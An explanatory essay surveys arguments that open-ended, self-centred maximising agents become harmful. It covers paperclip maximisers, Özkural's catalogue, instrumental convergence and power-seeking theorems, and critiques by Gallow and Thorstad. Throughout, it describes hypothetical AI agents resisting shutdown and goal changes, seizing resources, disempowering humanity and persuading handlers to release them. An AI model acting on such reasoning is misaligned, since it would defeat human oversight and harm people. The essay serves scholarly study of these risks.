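# The argument that a self-centred, reward-maximising agent turns harmful whatever objective it is given

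## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a machine that accumulates one thing for itself without limit will end up harming others, and that it hardly matters whether that thing is reward, knowledge, control, a longer existence or money. On this view, a noble-sounding objective such as understanding the universe is no safer in a powerful machine than a silly-sounding one such as making paperclips. The argument's vocabulary comes from decision theory, which describes how a rational chooser ranks its options, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from a score.

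### Rewards, utilities and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it ranks higher. People and chess programs are both agents. If parents give their child a gold star every evening that they find her room tidy, the star is a reward. It comes from outside her, after she has acted, and her parents decide when to give it. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number, and engineers build or train the system to increase the total it receives over time.

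The child also has her own ranking of how the evening might go. A utility function expresses an agent's ranking by giving each outcome a score. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. Suppose the child can tidy properly, which takes all evening and earns one star for certain. Or she can push everything under the bed, which fools her parents nine times in ten and leaves her time to earn a certain star for washing up. If her utility is the number of stars, tidying scores 1 and hiding the mess scores 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so she hides it. If her utility is 1 for a room that really is tidy and 0 for any other room, tidying scores 1 and hiding the mess scores 0, so she tidies. Her parents use the same reward scheme in both cases, and only her utility function differs. A reward maximiser is an agent whose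 utility equals the total reward it receives, like the child who counts stars.

An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. For the child who counts stars, a tidy room is an instrumental goal, so she gives it up as soon as hiding the mess under the bed works better. If a tidy room were her final goal, she would keep tidying after the stars ran out.

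### Whose quantity, and how much of it

A man who wants to be rich has a self-centred objective, because it concerns only his own wealth. A man who wants the world to contain as much money as possible, no matter who holds it, has an impersonal objective, but it still gives no weight to how people fare. An other-regarding objective does give weight to how things go for others, as when someone wants his neighbours to live well.

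A separate distinction is whether a goal can be fully satisfied. Wanting as much money as possible is open-ended, because more is always better. Wanting enough to pay off the mortgage is satiable, because another pound adds nothing once the debt is gone. If *q* is the amount of the quantity, an open-ended utility could be *u*(*q*) = *q*, and a satiable one could be *u*(*q*) = min(*q*, *c*), which rises until *q* reaches *c* and then stays flat. A utility can be open-ended even when it has an upper limit. For example, *u*(*q*) = *q*/(1 + *q*) never reaches 1, but every extra unit raises it a little, so an agent with that utility always has some reason to seek more.

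### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known example in this literature, a superintelligence that makes paperclips, has a goal that is open-ended but not self-centred. It comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. He considers what would follow if somebody built a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first uses paperclips to show that artificial minds need not share human motives. He thinks a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later describes an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip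 factories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, had already used the example in public in March 2003, when he mentioned in passing an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips. He was posting to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer, but people write conference papers months ahead, so it is unclear who thought of the example first.

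Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's version, the accident happens because the designers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the system one goal and its internal processes settle on another, which looks completely arbitrary to them. This is according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion. The entry also explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and because paperclips don't stir feelings the way curing cancer or winning a war would.

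On the natural reading of Bostrom's text, a paperclip counts towards the machine's goal wherever it is and whoever owns it. In the LessWrong definition, the machine instead maximises the number of squiggles (the entry's newer word for the paperclips) "in its collection". That wording would make the objective self-centred and give the machine a reason to steal other people's paperclips, which Bostrom's machine doesn't have. Bostrom's machine isn't selfish, and would presumably melt itself down at the end to make the last few clips. People still die in his story, so selfishness cannot be the whole explanation of the harm.

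The same LessWrong entry gives examples with grander goals. An optimiser could eliminate cancer by instantly vaporising every human being. A machine set on resolving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might convert all available matter into computing hardware. A machine that maximises smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, might rework every human face. These examples are the source of the claim that impressive objectives are no safer than making paperclips. The cancer and Riemann examples fit the standard account less neatly, because their goals can be fully achieved, with zero cancer or a single proof.

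Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence, high or low, puts almost no limit on what its goals could be. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, use it to answer the common objection that a truly intelligent machine would notice that making paperclips is a stupid goal. An agent uses its intelligence to reach its goal, and they see no reason why it should conclude along the way that the goal is pointless and take up art or human happiness instead. They compare this with David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not how often engineers would actually produce a brilliant machine with a silly goal.

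### Özkural's catalogue

The computer scientist Eray Özkural took a more hopeful approach in *Godseed*, a 2014 paper that he later revised and lengthened. He asked whether designers could give an autonomous machine a universal objective that isn't centred on human beings and still make it benevolent. He calls these objectives meta-rules and discusses eleven, most in a paragraph or two. His design approach was meant to keep out malevolent motives, but he found that seemingly benevolent objectives can still carry significant risk.

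The table gives the harm he foresees from each. The middle column is not his: it sorts the candidates by whose quantity they count.

| Candidate objective | Whose quantity | What Özkural fears |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve and spread life and culture | The world's | He rates it the best of the list because it combines two aims; his general warning about zeal still covers it |
| Maximise the number of free minds | The world's | Swarms of identical small minds, or so many new cultures that they exhaust resources and fight over the rest |
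| Maximise intelligence | The agent's own | The agent eats up the energy and matter of the solar system to improve its predictions |
| Maximise wisdom | The agent's own | Ruthless experiments, such as torturing people to measure their tolerance of pain; whole stellar systems digitised for an archive |
| Maximise energy production | The world's | The Earth becomes a nuclear furnace and fossil-fuel dump, and the ecosystem dies |
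| Behave like a human | Mixed | The whole human range, from Gandhi to Hitler |
| Seek pleasure | The agent's own | Lying, theft and murder for a little animal satisfaction |
| Accelerate evolution | The world's | Great waste, and artificial predators with artificial prey |
| Survive | The agent's own | The agent sees every other mind as a threat and kills all living things, humans first |
| Maximise control | The agent's own | Backdoors in every system and every individual, a tyranny with no further purpose |
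| Maximise capital | The agent's own | Wars, exploitation of people and subverted governments, all to secure profits |

Six of the eleven objectives measure something that belongs to the agent. Whether control is one of the six is debatable, since Özkural writes of the control bandwidth of the physical universe, but the machine he describes holds all of that control itself. Energy production is the objective most like maximising paperclips. It is impersonal and open-ended, and an agent pursuing it kills the ecosystem without any selfish motive.

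These predictions are only sketches, so they deserve limited weight. Özkural mentions other researchers' formal models of agents that seek knowledge or survival, but he doesn't derive his predictions from them. Some of the horror comes from the example he chose. Wanting to know more about the world doesn't favour torture in particular, and an agent with that goal might find black holes more interesting than people. But his example does show that nothing in the objective would count against torture.

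Özkural often describes both a harmful and a more benign version of an objective. He expects a survival agent to be quite peaceful if it has a star's worth of energy and no obsession with true immortality. An energy maximiser under proper control could serve as an automated ministry of energy. He observes that human society may itself be a collective intelligence that maximises capital, and that it has not yet completely destroyed itself. He had wanted to order his list of objectives from benevolent to malevolent, but gave up when he saw that the line was not so clear-cut. He concludes that no objective on the list is purely good or purely evil, and that any of them can harm somebody when an agent pursues it zealously.

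His remark about selfish machines is narrower. He holds that open-ended, selfish goals will harm someone when a fully autonomous agent pursues them. His remedies work by removing these conditions. He proposes selfless goals, mixtures of goals, and limits on an agent's resources and freedom of action.

The claim that an agent will harm someone is also much weaker than the claim that it will kill everyone. Özkural rejects the argument that a machine with a harmless-looking goal would probably wipe out humanity, because he finds its assumptions unlikely. A later paper, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), classifies the ways a malicious system could arise and cites him for a survey of goals that might lead to malevolent behaviour. That is an accurate description of his catalogue, but it gives a poor idea of his overall position.

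### The argument in steps

The premises listed below are a reconstruction of what the claim about self-centred agents needs. Neither Özkural nor Bostrom presents the argument as a list, and neither has endorsed this wording.

1. The agent maximises an open-ended quantity, so that more is always better.
2. The quantity is the agent's own: only what the agent itself receives, knows, controls or holds adds to it.
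3. How things go for others counts for nothing in it.
4. The agent and the others draw on the same resources, and each side can obstruct the other.
5. The agent is capable enough to prevail when they conflict.

The conclusion is that the agent will take what others need and disable those who could stop it, whatever the quantity happens to be.

A small piece of arithmetic shows what each premise contributes. Suppose the agent could seize the electricity supply of a town. Compared with leaving the supply alone, the seizure changes the agent's score by

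gain − cost − *w* × harm

where the gain is what the electricity adds to the agent's quantity, the cost is what the agent loses through resistance or punishment, the harm is the damage to the town, and *w* is the weight that the town's fate has in the objective. The agent seizes the supply if no other option is better and the sum is above zero.

Premise 1 keeps the gain positive however much the agent already has, as long as electricity can be turned into more of the quantity. Under premise 2, a gain counts only when it reaches the agent. If the agent wants knowledge, and the town is full of scientists who would use the electricity to make discoveries, those discoveries add nothing to the score if the scientists keep them to themselves. Premise 3 sets *w* to zero, so the harm drops out of the sum no matter how large it is. Premise 4 makes the harm real, since the town needs its electricity.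 It also gives the agent a further motive, since the townspeople might cut the cable first. Premise 5 makes the cost small.

With a gain of 1, a cost of 0.2, a harm of 1,000 and *w* at zero, the sum is 0.8 and the agent takes the supply. If *w* rises to one thousandth, the sum falls to −0.2 and the agent leaves the town alone. But if the gain then rises to 2, the sum is 0.8 again and the agent takes the supply. A little concern for others therefore protects them only while the gain is modest, and an open-ended objective keeps the agent looking for larger gains.

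The agent doesn't have to be malicious, or even dislike the townspeople, to harm them. According to the LessWrong entry, a general intelligence that nobody has specifically programmed to be benevolent would be almost as dangerous as one designed to be malevolent. The premises support that claim only when the agent gains by taking something and can get away with it.

Strictly speaking, premise 2 makes premise 3 redundant, because if only the agent's own holdings count, the fate of the town does not. But premise 3 can hold without premise 2, as with a paperclip maximiser, which gives no weight to people or to itself. The two premises are therefore worth keeping separate. Much of the danger that people attribute to a machine's selfishness may come from premise 3 alone, with premise 2 adding rivalry between agents that want the same kind of thing.

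The list does not specify the quantity to be maximised, which is why the argument is meant to hold for "whatever objective" the agent is given. The steps are the same whether the quantity is bits of knowledge, dollars or years of existence. The usual support for this is Steve Omohundro's account of basic AI drives, which holds that agents with very different goals all come to seek resources and protection from interference. But the argument covers only objectives that satisfy its premises, and other-regarding objectives do not. Bostrom recommends giving a superintelligence philanthropic values, with friendliness as its top goal. He expects such a machine to stay friendly, because a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. Citing his paperclip example as proof that every objective is deadly therefore goes further than he does.

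Premise 5 assumes more than its short wording suggests. Everitt and colleagues support it with a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Everitt and colleagues write that if two agents with very different intelligence in this sense have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. This is close to true by definition, but a high average over many environments does not guarantee success in a particular one, where the less intelligent side may have other advantages, such as owning the power stations. Bostrom responds to this gap by describing how capable a superintelligence could be. He argues that it could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their interference, and that even one on an isolated computer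 with only a text interface might talk its handlers into releasing it.

Conflict with a machine that strong could easily lead to disaster. A weaker agent that meets premises 1 to 4 has the same motive but a much larger cost term, so it may do better by trading with the town or waiting. The level of capability assumed in premise 5 largely determines whether the argument concludes that the agent "harms someone", as Özkural puts it, or that it ends humanity.

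## How different goals lead to the same means

Agents that want very different things often need the same things along the way. Someone saving for a motorbike and someone saving for a wedding may both want a summer job, and an employer who knows neither plan can still predict that both will apply. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents in general have reason to pursue the same few means, even when their final goals are very different. If the thesis is true, it explains why the argument doesn't need to specify what quantity the agent maximises.

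### The shared means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued against the idea that an AI system with a harmless goal will be harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He had listed four in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007): efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Bostrom (2012) built on this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* and listed five: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

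A machine whose only final goal is to calculate as many decimal places of pi as possible has a reason to stay on, even though it places no value on its own existence, because it can't calculate digits once it is switched off. It also has a reason to stop engineers from changing its goal to counting grains of sand, because it would then produce fewer digits, which is a worse outcome by its current goal. It has a reason to improve itself, because a faster algorithm yields more digits per second, and a reason to acquire resources, because extra computers and the electricity to run them yield more digits still. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible or to maximise the balance of the machine's own bank account.

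Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Nobody feels a drive to file a tax return, yet filing one is a fairly convergent goal, since it avoids trouble that would interfere with many other goals. A machine has reasons of this kind to pursue convergent goals, and other reasons can outweigh them. If nobody would trade with it otherwise, it might change its final goals to include keeping promises and let others verify the change. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock. Agents that lack cheap technology or face rivals of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile.

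The reasons are strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals. Bostrom argues that such an agent would want the resources of distant galaxies even if it cared only about what happens on one planet, because it could use the surplus to defend that planet and to work out how best to run it. He applies similar reasoning to goals that look satiable. A machine that wants 32 paperclips can make them in a few minutes, but it can't be perfectly certain that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources for further checks. Each check adds less than the last, but the machine carries on as long as nothing else has a higher expected utility. The argument would then cover the cancer and Riemann examples too, despite their finite goals. However, as Bostrom says, this reasoning about finite goals works only if checking uses up nothing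 the machine cares about, so even a slight preference for saving electricity would eventually end the checks.

### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalise the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. An example with two doors shows the core of their result. The left door leads to one room, and the right door opens onto a corridor that leads to three. The agent chooses a door and then settles in one room for ever. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is behind the right door. If every assignment is equally likely, an agent that heads for the best room will therefore go right three times in four.

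When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they are counting the ways a set of rewards can be arranged over the states. They take any set of rewards, whatever their size, and count how many arrangements favour each action. The action with more options is favoured by at least as many arrangements as the other if two conditions hold. What the agent can do after taking it must include a relabelled copy of what it could do after the other action, and no third action can lead to either set of states.

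Their measure of power, which they write POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

POWER is how well the agent could do from state *s*, on average, if we don't know its goal. *V*\* is the greatest discounted total reward it could collect from *s* onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to a reward one step later compared with a reward now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer influence it. E takes the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

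If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single inescapable room has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A free choice between two rooms has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and the corridor with three rooms has a POWER of 3/4. The chance of going right is also 3/4 because the left room's reward is itself an even draw between 0 and 1, so the probability that it falls below the best of the other three equals the average value of that best reward.

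The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power is not true by definition, and in some environments it is false. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment where an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. Moving to the state with more POWER is optimal only a third of the time.

The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend on the state and add up over time, and an agent that always acts optimally. The result about larger sets of end states also requires the agent to be patient. An agent that cares only about the next reward (γ = 0) is as likely to go left as right, because it compares the single room with the corridor. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the theory from optimal behaviour to the behaviour that real systems learn.

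The most important application here is shutdown, which models often represent as a state that the agent can never leave, like the room on the left. Avoiding that state is then optimal for most reward functions. But if the designers put all the reward on being shut down, shutdown has the greatest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

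### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees instead of rewards that add up over time. Each tree ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, which the agent may rank in any way. Every position in a tree offers the agent a set of lotteries (assignments of a probability to each outcome), one for each strategy it could follow from there.

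His "random agent" maximises expected utility, choosing at random when options tie, and its utility function is drawn at random. He puts three conditions on the draw. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probability of the draw unchanged, so that no outcome is favoured in advance. Every region in the space of possible utility functions must have a non-zero probability. And the probability that the agent rates all outcomes equally must be zero. These conditions are supposed to capture complete ignorance about an agent's final goals.

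Suppose an empty plot of land in a town could become a garden, a car park or a library. An agent with some influence on the council can secure the garden or the car park. In a stronger position, it could secure any of the three. The stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does and more, which is Tarsney's simplest sense of having more power (inclusion). An agent that likes the library best chooses the stronger position. An agent that prefers the garden or the car park can get its favourite from either position, so it picks between them with equal probability. If each use is equally likely to be the sole favourite, the agent chooses the stronger position with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3. More generally, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set of lotteries (Tarsney's Proposition 1).

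A stricter condition, called interiority, makes the choice certain. Suppose the agent can raise the chance of any one of three uses to 50 per cent, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. With more money it could raise that chance to 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. The old set of lotteries now lies wholly inside the new one without touching its edge, so the agent can improve on any old lottery by shifting a little probability towards an outcome it prefers. By Proposition 2, a random agent takes the money with probability 1.

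Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither relation applies to them exactly. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of outcomes regardless of which outcomes they contain. One position is more powerful than another in this looser sense if relabelling the outcomes turns the weaker position's set into part of the stronger position's set. Proposition 3 shows that a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, but not always more likely.

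His counterexample, applied to the plot, offers the agent either a fixed lottery or a choice between two lotteries. The fixed lottery gives the garden a chance of 1/2, the car park 1/3 and the library 1/6. In the same order, the alternative's two lotteries give chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The library has the same chance throughout, so only the other two uses matter. Agents that prefer the garden take the fixed lottery, agents that prefer the car park take the alternative, and each group is equally likely. The alternative's second lottery helps only agents that prefer the car park, and they would have chosen the alternative without it. A fourth relation, which combines relabelling with interiority, does make a random agent more likely to choose power.

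Several items on the older lists fall under these relations. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever the world does without it. An agent that survives can still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has many others. Free information works similarly, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Money, energy and computing power are closer to interiority, since they raise the chance of success at almost anything. All of these cases involve some idealisation, and Tarsney concedes that resources involve the most.

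He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which one a random agent is likely to prefer. Suppose the agent must choose between a veto and a lobby. With the veto, it can strike out one use of the plot, and a fair coin then decides between the other two. With the lobby, it can raise the chance of one use to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with anything except the car park prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 4/5 for the lobby. An agent that cares only about the garden prefers the lobby, which gives it 3/5, compared with 1/2 for the veto. A random agent could be more likely to resemble either one, depending on how it is drawn, and complete ignorance doesn't settle that. Many real options are like this, and in those cases instrumental convergence gives no prediction.

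An open-ended maximiser may be easier to predict than a random agent. If a few outcomes contain vastly more paperclips than the others, a paperclip maximiser resembles the agent that cares only about the garden, because it rates almost every other outcome far below the best ones.

Agents' behaviour is also easier to predict when absolute power is within reach, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, and most would run risks to get it. Suppose each of the three uses of the plot now has a 1/3 chance. The agent can accept those odds or gamble for absolute power. If it wins, it chooses the outcome, and if it loses, it is certain to get its worst outcome. The agent that cares only about the garden accepts a risk of failure of up to 2/3, because its expected utility without the gamble is only 1/3. The agent that merely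 dislikes the car park accepts a risk of up to 1/3. An agent that already expects 99 per cent of its maximum utility accepts a risk of at most 1 per cent.

Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents will behave in a world of many strong rivals, where no agent can hope for such power and a bid for power is dangerous. Premise 5 therefore supports the argument in two ways, since great capability makes a conflict easier to win and also makes it more predictable that an agent will want to win one.

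### From useful to worth pursuing

Bostrom's official statement of the thesis says that certain achievements would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those achievements. Gallow rejects the inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail.

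Gallow then tests the second claim directly, again using an agent with randomly drawn desires. He assumes that we expect no possible world to satisfy the agent better than another, that the agent is as likely to like a world more than we expect as less, and that learning how much it likes one world reveals nothing about the others. In a one-off choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they lead to.

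That result covers acts with no further choices after them. When there are later choices, Gallow finds much the same tendency as in the theorems. An agent that can take today's prize, or wait and take one of many later ones, will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be its favourite. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. But he sees no reason to think that gaining resources or improving itself would leave less to chance for the agent, and he suspects that a smarter agent would find its own future choices harder to foresee.

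Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game and keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices than stopping, so, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Tarsney's argument for survival avoids this example because it assumes that a living agent that does nothing can reach the same outcomes as a dead one. Gallow counts the agent's own choices as part of the outcome, so idling and being dead are different outcomes, and an agent might prefer being dead. He describes outcomes this finely because real agents can care about what they do. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to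 repurpose humanity's atoms.

Gallow largely confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Changing its desires leads to one outcome, while keeping them gives it a choice of two. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent now values most, it will keep its desires two times in three.

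Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but once it drops the goal, it has nothing to neglect. This is a fair point about whether we can call the agent irrational after the change. But an expected utility maximiser judges the change beforehand, by its present utility function. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi would still expect to compute fewer of them if it agreed to count sand instead. The objection therefore weakens a claim about rationality in general more than it weakens a prediction about how maximisers will behave.

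Gallow's criticism most weakens the inference from "useful" to "will probably pursue", but it also weakens Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Even a real bias may be slight. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but any one person is still very unlikely to choose it. The criticism applies less to the self-centred maximiser than to an agent with random desires, because the maximiser wants more of one particular quantity and we therefore know roughly what it would count as a loss. If the quantity is money or computed digits, an agent that takes a month off to build a second computer loses only a month's output, and it may make that up many times over.

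Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that before we can say resources serve almost any goal, we need an account of what it is to promote a goal. He examines accounts based on raising the goal's probability and accounts based on how well the world fits the goal, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. He objects to the wording of the thesis. Bostrom writes of the chances that a goal will be realised, but it's unclear what that means for an open-ended goal, since there is no moment at which a machine has calculated as many digits as possible. Researchers who prove theorems about expected utility sidestep the problem by stipulating that a means is useful if it raises expected utility. They then need a reason to think that real systems behave like expected utility maximisers, which Tarsney openly treats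 as a substantive assumption.

### From seeking power to disempowering people

An agent might pursue power without pursuing very much of it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that an argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would pursue these means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

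The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and he finds that they don't establish the stronger claim. An agent can resist shutdown without trying to disempower anyone, and only the unproved conjecture about resources connects the two. POWER also isn't sinister in itself, since it is useful even to an agent that wants to save the whales.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can remove the threat by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide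 to what the agent will do, yet the original argument about shutdown relied on it. The two-door example has the same weakness, since dividing the room on the left into ten small rooms would make the agent tend to go left.

He also doubts that rearranging rewards is a guide to how real agents behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. By the same reasoning, if an agent learned its values in reasonably well-chosen conditions, those values weren't picked at random, and the fact that most rearrangements of its rewards favour seeking power doesn't show that it could easily have ended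 up doing so.

These objections weaken the forecast that the systems people actually build will seek catastrophic amounts of power. They do less to weaken the conditional claim about an agent that meets all five premises. In the arithmetic for the town's electricity, Thorstad stays out of the bank because *w*, the weight he gives to harm to others, is well above zero. Premise 3 sets *w* to zero, so only the cost holds such an agent back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that AI systems may want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction. Their example also relies on concern for others, since a state that seeks power may care at least modestly about the people in competing states and so needn't obliterate them all.

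Even where *w* is zero, more power for one agent need not mean less for everyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who would all accept any topping another friend proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. His propositions and the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern how likely an agent is to seek power as a means to other goals. They don't cover agents that want control or survival for its own sake. How much harm follows from seeking power depends on whether the agent can get what it wants only at other people's expense.

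## Why an objective that counts only the agent sets it against others

Two identical paperclip maximisers that share a workshop and a tonne of steel have no conflict, because a clip counts towards both machines' goal whichever one makes it. If one has worn tools and can make only 10,000 clips from the tonne, while the other can make 12,000, the worn machine does best by handing over the steel. Now suppose each machine wants as many clips as possible in its own store. The machines are still identical, but a clip that goes into one store can't go into the other. The worn machine will keep the steel unless the other offers it more than 10,000 clips.

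### Common aims and separate aims

Philosophers call the aim of filling the world with clips agent-neutral, and the aim of filling one's own store agent-relative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, and Derek Parfit introduced the current terms in 1984. On Nagel's test, a reason is agent-relative if its general form has to refer to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. Suppose a man could cheer up a friend by phoning her. If his reason is that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, because he would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. If it matters that she is his friend, the reason refers to him and is agent-relative.

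In Parfit's terms, an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, and an agent-relative theory gives different people different ones. Egoism is agent-relative because each person's aim is to promote his own welfare, while utilitarianism is agent-neutral because everyone's aim is to promote welfare, no matter whose it is.

Agent-relative aims aren't always selfish, since a mother who puts her own children first has one. They don't always conflict either. For example, two people can each want to finish their own crossword without getting in each other's way. Self-centred agents become rivals when the quantities they maximise draw on the same limited supply, which is premise 4 of the argument. Agents with agent-neutral aims can also be rivals if their aims differ, as when one machine aims to make paperclips, another aims to make staples, and both need the same steel.

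Premise 2 adds a rivalry that remains even when two agents are exactly alike. The bad effect for people is that a self-centred agent lacks the reason that an impersonal maximiser of knowledge would have to leave the town's scientists their electricity. The good effect is that a thousand self-centred copies would have to watch one another, unless each counted the others' holdings as its own. A thousand copies of an impersonal maximiser would work together perfectly against anybody who got in their way, so an impersonal objective could be the more dangerous one in a machine that is easy to copy.

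### How self-centred agents defeat their own aims

Suppose two self-centred agents hold 50 units of electricity each, and each can spend 10 units on weapons. If only one of them arms, it seizes 30 units from the other and ends up with 70, leaving the other with 20. If both arm, neither can seize anything and both end up with 40. Each agent therefore gets more by arming, whether the other is unarmed (70 instead of 50) or armed (40 instead of 20). So both arm and end up with 40 units each, although they would have had 50 each if neither had armed.

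This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest is what Parfit called "directly collectively self-defeating". By his definition, quoted in Adams (1989), a theory has this flaw when it is certain that, if everybody successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them will be worse achieved than if nobody had. *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (Budolfson, 2024) points out that this can happen when everyone has all the relevant information and follows self-interest correctly. Making the two agents more intelligent would not by itself prevent the arms race, but changing their objective would. If both wanted the highest total, neither would arm, because the total is 100 units with no weapons, 90 if one of them arms and 80 if both do.

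Parfit argued that a plausible moral theory must not be directly collectively self-defeating. A theory fails this test if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims under the theory are achieved less well than if no one had. This gives people a reason to reject self-interest as a morality, but it doesn't change what a machine maximises once its designers have fixed its objective. The machine can predict that everyone would do better if no one had weapons and still arm itself because that gives it a higher score.

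### Dividing 100 units

In the simplest case, nobody can resist the agent. It divides 100 units of resources between itself and everyone else, keeping *x* and leaving 100 − *x*. If only its own share counts and more is always better, it keeps all 100. This holds whether its utility is *x*, √*x* or log *x*, because all three are highest at *x* = 100. With √*x*, the hundredth unit adds only 0.05 to the agent's utility, compared with 1 for the first, but the agent still keeps it because leaving it to someone else would add nothing.

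Now let the agent give others a weight of *w* and itself a weight of 1 − *w*, so that *w* = 0.5 means it counts both equally. (In the earlier sum about the town's electricity, the agent's own gain always had a weight of 1.) With logarithmic utilities, it maximises

(1 − *w*) log *x* + *w* log(100 − *x*)

This is highest where (1 − *w*)/*x* = *w*/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 100(1 − *w*), so a weight of 0.1 leaves the others 10 units. With linear utilities, each unit is worth 1 − *w* if the agent keeps it and *w* if the others get it, so the agent takes everything whenever *w* is below 0.5. The table shows how many units the others get.

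| Weight on others | Linear | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 15.5 | 30 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 48 | 49 |

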